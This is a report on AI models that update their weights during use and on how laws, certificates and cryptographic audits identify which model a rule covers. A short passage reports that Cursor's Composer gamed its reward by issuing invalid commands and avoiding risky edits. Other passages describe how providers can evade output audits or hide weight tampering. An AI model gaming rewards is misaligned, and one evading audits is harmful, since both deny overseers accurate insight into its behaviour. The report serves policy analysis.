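# When a released AI model keeps changing its weights: which model do release, compute and certification rules apply to?

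## Why rules assume a model that stays the same

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most AI laws treat a model as a finished product whose weights stay the same after a company has trained, tested and released it. Some models now change their own weights while people use them, either for one request or permanently. It is then unclear whether a law, test report or certificate refers to the model the company released or the one that answered the user.

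### Weights, training and inference

Engineers call these numbers weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the small processing units that make up a model. Training sets the weights automatically. The model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In later stages, developers train the model further, for example to give answers that people prefer.

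A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment. Developers save many checkpoints during training and eventually release one of them. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

Inference is the use of the model after training. In an ordinary model, inference reads the weights without changing them. When a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation, it is usually only because the software feeds the earlier messages back in with each new one. A provider with many users loads the same checkpoint onto many machines, so all the running copies have identical weights.

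The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, which a common rule of thumb puts at six per weight per token of training text. Legislators have used training compute to pick out the models that deserve attention because it roughly indicates a model's capability and developers can estimate it before training starts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of possible rules for inference, found that every threshold it reviewed counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference.

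### Release, registration and conformity assessment

Four bodies of law matter most here.

- The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It applies in part already and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.
- California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, makes developers of "frontier models" (general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute) publish a report on each new or substantially modified model.
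- New York's RAISE Act will make frontier developers file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.
- US medical device law requires many manufacturers to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration before they sell a device, and it lets the agency approve a list of future changes at the same time.

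Release is the point at which people outside the company get access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes releasing a model, by download or through an online interface, from deploying a system, which is a product that combines one or more models with other software. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The legal definitions are slightly different. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the *first* making available of a system or general-purpose model in the Union. This happens only once for each product, and many duties are due at or before that point.

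Registration is one example. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the provider of a listed high-risk system must register itself and the system in an official database before the system goes on the market. The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry includes the system's trade name and any further "unambiguous reference" by which others can identify and trace it. If an outside body has certified the system, the entry also includes the certificate's number and expiry date. The provider must keep the entry up to date.

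The certificate follows a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. These duties do not apply yet. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, moved the start date for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another.

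### Why a rule has to name a model

A test result applies to particular weights. If an evaluator finds that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon, that figure describes one checkpoint under certain conditions. It carries over to other weights only if there is reason to think they behave alike. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that may be tied to one file: a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make the model misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Any ordinary way of teaching the model something new produces a different checkpoint, so the operator has to build that evidence again. Liu, Lu and colleagues consider losing the certification a bigger burden than the computing time. They have a reason to stress this problem, since they are proposing a technical remedy, but anyone who tests one file and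 then ships another does face it.

Duties must also apply to a named model, if only so that an inspector can tell whether a company has met them. The report required by SB 53 must give the model's release date and intended uses, and a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Each report covers one model, and a "substantially modified version" needs its own report, so the number of reports a company must produce depends on what counts as a separate model.

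In liability cases, the question of which model a rule applies to usually comes up after something has gone wrong. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Such a fine presupposes a model that broke a rule and a company responsible for it. The problem is more direct in SB 53, which counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or injury. An investigator would have to know which weights the developer did authorise, but if a model changes its weights all day, a list of authorised weights would be out of date before it was complete.

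Legislators did consider that AI systems change. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Act has a separate term, substantial modification, for certain changes after sale. SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning towards its threshold. But a change is usually a single event, in which somebody decides to retrain the model, tests the result and issues a new version. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes the routine for a full retraining: because it overwrites every weight, the developer has to rerun the tests for the whole system against a frozen baseline, and keeps the old checkpoint in case the new one performs poorly. A rule can handle this kind of change by treating each version as a separate product.

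The assumption that a model stays the same also used to fit the technology, and mostly still does. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a machine-learning paper from January 2026, observes that most AI systems stay static after deployment.

Rules assume a model that stays the same partly for a technical reason. A model that learns a new task tends to get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason current language models are largely static. They add that if researchers solve the problem, a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour, because a malicious user feeds it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

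Exceptions have begun to appear. Wilf-Townsend (2025) reports in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that in December 2025 the company behind the coding assistant Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day, and argues that models which learn in use would strain rules built around finished products. In test-time training, a model keeps training on the text it is given while it works. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models of up to 3 billion weights in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights diagnose its own mistakes and edit its weights directly, without training. One such edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on problems it had never seen. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the old division between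 training and inference is giving way to a range of timescales on which weights change. The research models are small next to the leading commercial ones, and Cursor's updates still came from the company, so this is early evidence about where the technology is going.

### The example model

This report illustrates the problem with an invented model, called the example model. It has 70 billion parameters, and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb above. It serves 10 million requests a day, or roughly 116 a second, from many running copies. At each request it learns from 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 English words) using an update rule, a fixed procedure that turns the input and the current weights into new weights.

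A single request adds 10,000 tokens, which is one part in 1.5 billion of the original training text. All the requests together add 100 billion tokens a day, which equals the entire original training text after 150 days. Which figure matters depends on what the provider does with the changes to the weights, and the example model comes in three variants.

- *Discarded updates.* The provider throws the changes away after each request, and the next request starts again from the released checkpoint. No running copy ever gets more than 10,000 tokens of learning away from the released weights. Still, the weights that finished the answer are ones that nobody tested, and a moment later they no longer exist.
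- *Retained updates.* The provider keeps the changes for the user whose request caused them. Someone who sends 20 requests a day adds 200,000 tokens of learning daily, or 73 million in a year. If every user did the same, there would be 500,000 users and as many different sets of weights.
- *Shared updates.* The provider merges the changes into the weights that serve everyone. If it does so once a day, all users get the same model on any given day, and each day's model has learned from 100 billion more tokens than the last.

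Retained and shared updates are forms of continual learning, because what the model learns in one use affects later ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly counts a system as learning continually only if information from inference goes back into it and influences its later behaviour.

Suppose the provider tested the released checkpoint in January and published a report on the results. In June, after the weights have changed, a user gets a harmful answer. The January tests and report were about the model that gave this answer only if it still counts as the same model. There are at least five possible criteria for that, and a changed model can meet one while failing another.

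- Identical weights: every number in the running copy equals the corresponding number in the released checkpoint.
- Descent from the same training run: the weights may differ, so long as someone can trace them back through a series of updates to the run that produced the released checkpoint.
- The same update rule: the weights may differ, so long as the procedure that changes them is the one that the provider released.
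- Behaviour within the same limits: the changed model still performs within the bounds that applied to the released version, whatever its weights are.
- The same responsible company: whoever answered for the model at release still answers for it now.

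## How a model changes its weights while in use

Most test-time training relies on gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a model in the first place, but runs it on a few thousand tokens from one user instead of trillions from the web. One line describes the update rule:

W(t) = W(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W(t−1); x(t))

Here x(t) is the piece of input that the model has just read. Test-time training changes only a subset of the weights, called the fast weights. W(t−1) is the fast weights before the update, and W(t) is the fast weights after it. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the model did on an exercise based on x(t). The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased, so subtracting it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

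A user's text doesn't come with right answers, so the training exercise has to be "self-supervised", meaning that it is made from the text itself. One such exercise is predicting the next token, which the document already contains. Another common exercise takes place inside a single layer of the network. The layer turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and learns to produce the value from the key. It then turns the token into a third list, the query, and runs the query through the updated weights to get its output. NVIDIA, which researches such layers, calls the learning step "update" and the output step "apply". *Device-Cloud Collaborative Correction for On-Device Recommendation* (2025) uses a layer of this kind in a recommendation system. There, the key is a deliberately corrupted version of the token, and the value holds the information worth reconstructing.

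### One request, step by step

Suppose a layer has a single fast weight, w, which is 1.0 in the released checkpoint. The layer predicts a value by multiplying the key by w. The loss is the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. The first token has key 2 and value 3. The layer predicts 1.0 × 2 = 2, which is 1 too low, so the loss is 1. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4, and the weight rises to 1.0 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. On the same token the layer would now predict 2.8, with a loss of only 0.04.
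2. The second token has key 1 and value 1. The layer predicts 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. The gradient is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the weight falls to 1.32.
3. The query is 3. The layer outputs 1.32 × 3 = 3.96, where the released weight would have given 3.0.
4. The system either puts the weight back to 1.0 or keeps 1.32.

A real layer has thousands or millions of fast weights and produces an output for every token, but the arithmetic is the same. The final weight also depends on the order of the tokens. If the two tokens arrive in reverse order, the layer makes no error on the token with key 1, and the weight ends at 1.4 instead of 1.32. A model can therefore end up with different weights for two users who give it the same facts in a different order.

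In the last step, the weight returns to 1.0 if the update is discarded and stays at 1.32 if it is retained. Shared updates need a step that the formula does not include, in which the provider either combines many different final values into one weight or pools the users' data and trains on all of it.

### Which weights change, and what that achieves

Test-time training for language models began as a way to reduce the computation needed for long documents. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, uses attention to process every earlier token each time it produces a new one, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Recurrent networks avoid this by summarizing the text so far in a fixed-size block of numbers called the hidden state. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) proposed making the hidden state the weights of a small model inside the layer,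 so that each update to the state is a training step. The small model can be linear or a small neural network. In a network with 125 million parameters, one gradient step on a token reduced the loss on that token. The layer trains a new series of weights for every text it processes, even after release.

Layers like these usually replace attention, so a developer who wants them has to train a new model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add the ability to an existing model. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP has three weight matrices, and the method updates only the last. The model reads text in chunks and changes this matrix after each one. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens work best. The training target comes from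 the tokens that follow, because memorising the current token does little to help the layer predict the next one. At the end of each document, the system resets the weights so that nothing carries over to the next document.

Feng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the same roughly 35 billion extra tokens, one with the method and one without. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, the method raised average accuracy modestly, from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy was slightly lower with the method (96.1%) than without it (96.6%). On the larger Qwen3-14B, the method added 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens, while YaRN, an established way of adjusting how a model encodes the position of tokens, added 13.4 points without changing any weights during use. Combining the two worked slightly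 better than YaRN alone.

Tandon and colleagues compute the loss at the end of the network, where the model predicts the next token, and use it to update weights in the last quarter of the blocks. They call this end-to-end training. Each of those blocks has two MLPs, one that changes and one that stays fixed to protect what the model learned before release. In their 760-million-parameter model, about 88 million weights (12%) change. The same share of the example model would be 8 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes for every running copy. The method updates the weights about once every thousand tokens, so each request to the example model would produce about ten sets of weights. Their model also trains on its own answer when the answer is long enough to fill a batch.

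Switching on these updates in an ordinary model achieves little. In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues found that a normally trained network gained very little from them, whereas a network trained with the updates running performed almost as well as full attention. In this kind of training, the developer runs the updates on each training text, measures the loss *after* them, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss. The checkpoint a provider would release is therefore designed as a starting point for later changes. A test with the updates switched off would examine a model that the developer never optimised for use in that state.

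With 3 billion parameters, the end-to-end model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. But its updated weights hold something like the gist of a document, and it was very bad at recalling details. When the researchers hid a pass key in a text of 128,000 tokens, the end-to-end model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

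An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds two thin matrices next to a large one and trains only those. If the large matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million weights, and an adapter of rank 16 contains 262,000, or 0.4% as many. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an adapter needs about as much memory as a short iPhone video. A system can train an adapter on a document, answer questions about the document and then delete the adapter, which restores the released model exactly. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) cites work that adapts models to long inputs with few extra parameters, and examines which parts of an input are worth training on. In its method, the model first picks out the relevant passages. Much of the training's effectiveness depends on which passages are chosen,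 so the model's selection helps shape the update.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the model controls nearly every part of the update to its weights. Given new information, it writes its own training examples, and the resulting weight changes persist. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* reports that the model can also choose the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A provider could truthfully say that the procedure has not changed since release, even though the procedure follows the model's choices and the model keeps changing.

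In some recent work, models edit weights without using a formula. Liu, as described earlier, had a model edit its own weights without training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, repaired a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra read the small model's weights, found a fault that made it reason in loops, and changed about 130,000 of the weights, or 0.016%. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. An engineer directed this repair, so it is not an example of a product changing itself in use, but it shows that the share of weights changed can be a very poor guide to how much behaviour changed.

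### Why training on one input helps

A few more training steps on one input can improve even a model with billions of weights that was trained on trillions of tokens, though it is not obvious why. Researchers used to explain the gains mainly by saying that an input unlike anything in the training set gives the model something new to learn. This explanation works less well for large models, because they have seen text similar to most of what users send them.

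In *Specialization After Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose that even large models are too small to represent everything they need to. Training spreads a limited number of weights over a vast number of concepts, so the weights are a compromise among them. Any one input involves only a few of these concepts, so test-time training can shift capacity towards those few. It can neglect the rest because the next few answers will not need them.

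The paper's mathematical model assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal numbers. This common but unproven assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, the paper shows that training at test time can give a substantially smaller error than a single model trained for all inputs, even on familiar data. The argument also relies on related images sharing just a few concepts. The researchers found that this held in the image collection ImageNet by training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers down into separate concepts. Experiments with models of different sizes, on images and text, identified where specialising helps most.

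If they are right, discarding updates has a technical benefit as well as being tidy, because weights specialised for a user's tax return are a worse starting point for that user's next question about French cooking. A model that retained its updates would need some way to keep the new knowledge without the narrowing, which is again the forgetting problem.

### When changing weights is the same as reading

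Ordinary models also adapt to a document, through attention, but people don't usually call this a change to the model. The model stores a key and a value for every token. For each later token, it compares that token's query with all the stored keys and adds up the values, counting those with matching keys more heavily. Standard attention puts each comparison through an exponential function, so the model has to keep every key and value. Linear attention replaces the exponential with plain multiplication, so the model can add each new key and value to a running total of fixed size.

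The worked example above gives the same answer if the weight stays at 1.0 and the layer stores two notes, one for each token. The first note has key 2 and value 0.2, and the second has key 1 and value −0.08. (Each value is the layer's error on that token multiplied by −0.2, which is the learning rate times the −2 that comes from squaring.) For the query 3, the output is 3 × 1.0 + 3 × 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 1 × (−0.08) = 3.96. An engineer can describe this as a weight that moved from 1.0 to 1.32 or as a fixed weight of 1.0 with two notes about the text, and no test of the outputs could distinguish the two.

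Researchers already knew this for simple layers. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, proved it for a much wider class, in which the small model inside the layer can itself have several layers as long as the last one is linear and adds no constant. The output after any number of updates is then

output = φ(q) × [W(0) + φ(k₁)g₁ + φ(k₂)g₂ + …]

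where W(0) is the last layer's starting weights, q is the query, the k's are the keys, φ stands for whatever the earlier layers do to them, and each g is the correction that the loss produced for one token. The corrections play the part of the values in attention. Adding momentum, a common refinement in which each step continues partly in the direction of the ones before, only changes the values.

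This result came from experiments that made no sense if the layer was memorising keys and values. Taking more gradient steps on each input improved the memorising but made the model's answers worse. Retraining a language model with the sign of every update reversed, so that each step made the layer worse at memorising, slightly improved perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 16.43 to 16.19. This is easy to explain if the layer is a form of attention, because reversing the sign just reverses the values, and the rest of the network learns to compensate. Removing the extra machinery piece by piece until only standard linear attention remained gave a perplexity of 16.80, against 15.93 for the best intermediate version, so the machinery has only a small effect.

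The match with linear attention is looser if the small model's earlier layers change as well, because φ then depends on everything the model has read. The formula still has the form of linear attention, but it is not the fixed operation the term usually refers to. The match is closest when only the last layer changes. The method of Feng and colleagues fits this case because it updates one final matrix by adding a term for each chunk.

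| Design | What changes | Does the equivalence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that learn keys and values | A small model inside each layer | Yes, if the small model's last layer is linear and adds no constant |
| In-place training | The last matrix of some MLPs | Yes, by the form of its update |
| End-to-end training | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | The proof does not cover it |
| Adapters trained on a document | Small added matrices | The proof does not cover it |
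| Self-written training data and direct edits | Whatever the training or the edit alters | No |

The distinction between weights and context can be blurry even where the proof does not apply. Tandon and colleagues point out that their end-to-end model can also be seen as a recurrent network whose hidden state consists of weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) groups fast weights, linear attention and several other designs together because they all store information from earlier tokens in a compact state and use it to process later tokens.

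Some of these designs are already in large models. DeltaNet, a popular form of linear attention, is mathematically the same as test-time training with a single linear layer and a squared error. The worked example is therefore a DeltaNet with one weight. Engineers have tested a variant of DeltaNet at large scale in Kimi Linear, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a law treated any change of weights during use as creating a new model, it would be unclear whether Kimi Linear becomes a new model with every token it reads or never changes. A provider could also change how the law treats a product by rewriting the product's documentation.

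For these designs, a legal rule that depends on whether the weights change would be arbitrary. A better test would be whether the change outlasts the request. The contents of a context window and a discarded weight change both vanish when the answer is finished, while a retained change affects later answers whether the provider stores it as weights or as a page of notes. The rule would not be arbitrary when a company retrains a whole model on its users' behaviour and gives everyone the result, because no short list of notes reproduces that change. This is the kind of weight change that companies have put into products.

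### What is in use in December 2026

The coding assistant Cursor is the best-documented commercial case of a model whose weights change while it is in use. The company gathered data from all its users, retrained the model centrally and gave everyone the same new checkpoint. It did not use test-time training.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a reward. In a simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show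 nothing below that point. The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so the team had to release each new version before it could train the next. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, so at 400 million requests a day, each version would have handled about 25 to 33 million requests before being replaced. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

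By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The team collected billions of tokens from users' sessions, turned the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusted all the weights. It then ran the new version through a set of tests and released it if nothing had become significantly worse. Unlike test-time training, this cycle leaves time to check an update before it reaches users, but only if the check takes less than five hours.

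Composer also learned unwanted behaviours. The team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so on tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue invalid commands to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it did not write. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would mean many changing models instead of one.

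It is unclear how much of this continues. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, has renamed it Grok Build. The menu on the product's front page, Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok models but not Tab or Composer. The published accounts of updates every few hours are good evidence that a company can run a product this way, but they predate the new name and only weakly suggest that Grok Build is still run like this.

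In December 2025 no major lab had released a general-purpose model that kept changing its own weights as people used it, and a year later that still appears to be true. Products increasingly learn from use, but mostly by other means. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that save useful memories, revise their own instructions and test proposed changes, with a person to approve them. These methods are cheap and easy to reverse. Routine weight updates are harder to trust, because a team would first need to work out how to protect privacy, guard against poisoned data, limit forgetting and undo a bad update. Companies that want to change weights can train adapters on top of a fixed model, as Google's Vertex AI platform allows, but someone has to start each training run.

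Newer companies promise more. Noeri, a start-up that raised $110 million in November 2026, uses its website, *The plural of intelligence*, to advertise specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work" inside the firms that own them. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, who wrote the company's vision statement, also co-wrote the end-to-end paper with Tandon and colleagues. Noeri promises upgrades to "tools & models", which could mean anything from new instructions to weights that change every day.

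## Identifying a model by its stored weights

The strictest way to specify which model a rule covers is to identify the exact weights in its checkpoint. Engineers do this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. A common choice is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a digest. Evaluators can therefore identify the exact checkpoint they tested by including its digest in their report.

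A digest identifies a file but not its publisher, so publishers add a digital signature, which they compute from the digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can hash the file again and check the signature against the result, as *Sentry* (2025), a paper on signing models and datasets, explains. A model also needs files for its settings and tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for listing the hashes of all the model's files and putting one signature on the whole list. NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its public catalogue this way. A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the model is safe or that a company's servers are running it.

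Official records use looser identifiers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for signatories to document their models. IBF Solutions' copy of the form, *Model Documentation Form*, has one field for the model's name and public versions and another for evidence of authenticity, "where available". A provider that distributes files can enter a hash there, and one that runs the model as an online service can enter a web address, which stays the same when the weights change. A trade name in the EU database, a version name or a vehicle's software identification number likewise changes only when somebody decides a change matters.

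### One changed weight gives a new digest

In the worked example above, one weight moved from 1.0 to 1.32. In a common two-byte format, this changes the stored value from 3F80 to 3FA9, which flips three of the checkpoint's 1.12 trillion bits. The changed checkpoint has a digest unrelated to the original's, so someone comparing the two digests can't tell whether one weight moved or all 70 billion did.

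If the example model updates its weights every thousand tokens, it produces about ten sets of weights per request and 100 million a day. If updates are discarded after each request, a running copy matches the registered digest only until the first update of each request. If updates are retained for each user, the user's copy never matches again after their first long request. Under a rule that required a match, nearly every answer would come from an unregistered model. The provider could keep up only if updates were shared and merged once a day, which would mean hashing and registering 365 checkpoints a year.

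For large models, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the hashes into a single digest using a structure called a Merkle tree. If test-time training changes only the last quarter of the blocks, the hashes of the other layers stay valid. The provider could then show that most of the model is exactly what the evaluators tested, and identify the layers that have changed.

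Exact matching already causes trouble with frozen models. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The signature on the original weights doesn't cover this file, which a third party often makes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit. The repositories lacked a record of the software environment, for which the file format has no field. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. When they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, a detail of the quantization recipe, seven of the eight files they tried came out identical.

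A stored file can also stay the same while the model changes. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of a few levels, so an interval of values rounds to the same level. The in-cell method of Liu and colleagues adds a correction to each weight, too small to move it out of its interval. The model computes with the corrected weights, but rounding them gives back the released 4-bit codes. Models learned 83–99% of a set of new facts this way. In one sequence of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first batch of facts, while the released codes were still intact. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the original validation carries over to the updated model. Checking only the 4-bit file would miss the change, so the digest would have to cover the weights the machine uses, including the corrections.

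### Saving every version or replaying it

The provider of the example model could keep a copy of every set of weights, so that an investigator could later examine the set that produced a harmful answer. The storage needed depends heavily on what the provider saves.

| What the provider saves once per request | Per request | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole checkpoint (70 billion weights at 2 bytes) | 140 GB | 1.4 exabytes |
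| Only the fast weights (8 billion) | 16 GB | 160 petabytes |
| The input (10,000 tokens at about 4 bytes) | 40 KB | 400 GB |

An exabyte is a million terabytes, so the first option is not feasible. Logging the inputs takes less space than saving three checkpoints a day, and in principle it lets an investigator reconstruct the weights by rerunning the updates. This requires the base weights, the exact update code and settings, the inputs in their original order, and the seeds of any random choices. If the model also trains on its own answers, the log should include those too.

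If updates are discarded, the investigator starts from the released checkpoint and replays one request. If they are retained, the replay must cover everything the user has sent since release, which is 73 million tokens after a year. Monthly snapshots would cut this to about 6 million, but one snapshot of the fast weights for 500,000 users takes up 8 petabytes. Shared updates are the easiest to archive, since a year of daily checkpoints takes up 51 terabytes, but recreating a checkpoint from the log would mean repeating the training on all users' data. The log would also contain everything those users typed, and deleting one person's entries for privacy would make it impossible to reproduce any later shared version exactly.

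An investigator also needs to know that the provider hasn't rewritten the log. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a scheme in which each update leaves a record that commits the trainer to the data used and the weights before and after the update. A checker replays a random sample of the records. If the checker replays 1% of them, the chance of catching at least one of 300 falsified updates is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the provider falsified only one update, such as the one that caused the harm, the chance is only 1%.

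### Why a replay may not match

Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions depends on how many requests are processed at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely token.

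Engineers can prevent this with code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the load. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs were identical to the last bit, with an overhead of about 61.5%. Another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. One user's need for a reproducible answer can also slow other users' requests. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed such an answer. However, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports bit-for-bit agreement between training and inference with minimal overhead. Exact replay therefore seems feasible, but a provider has to plan for the engineering work and any slowdown.

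Rounding differences matter more for a model that keeps learning. In a frozen model, a rounding difference can change the rest of one answer, but the next request starts from the same weights. If the model retains its updates, the difference enters the weights and carries over into the next update. After a year of updates, an honest replay could produce slightly different weights, which would have a completely different digest.

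The investigator could accept a near match, but this leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai found that small changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights in a 4-bit file could be indistinguishable from the differences that untampered software environments produce, and that a targeted edit could evade their statistical test. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model, described earlier, had a large effect while changing only 0.016% of the weights. These were different models and different kinds of edit, but even a very small tolerance can allow changes that matter.

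### Checking the model from its answers

Users and regulators often can't see a provider's logs, only the model's answers. They can check a service by sending the same prompts to it and to a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of this kind that used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Its detection rate for quantization or watermarking was typically 77.4%, with false alarms limited to 5%. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each audit, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released.

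The results depend on the model and on the provider's honesty. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the same test caught quantization of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. Classifiers they trained to recognise quantized models by their writing were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider can also spot likely audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

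The test can't distinguish a legitimate update from a substitution, because it only checks whether the answers have changed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and after 42 training steps the test flagged it more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A copy of the example model that retains its updates takes 42 steps within its first five requests, though these may be larger or smaller than the steps in the experiment. The test could miss updates in a copy that discards them. The audit prompts were 100 characters long and the answers at most 50 tokens, so a model that updates every thousand tokens would not update during the audit. It would pass, but users with long documents would get answers from weights the audit never tested.

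Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive check. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so they should choose almost the same tokens, and in practice over 98% match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, with no extra overhead for the provider. But the checker needs the weights. For the example model, the checker would first have to use the replay log to recreate the weights as they were when the model answered. Small rounding differences at that stage would be tolerable because the method already allows for them, but Karvonen and colleagues tested it on fixed models.

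### Trusting the hardware

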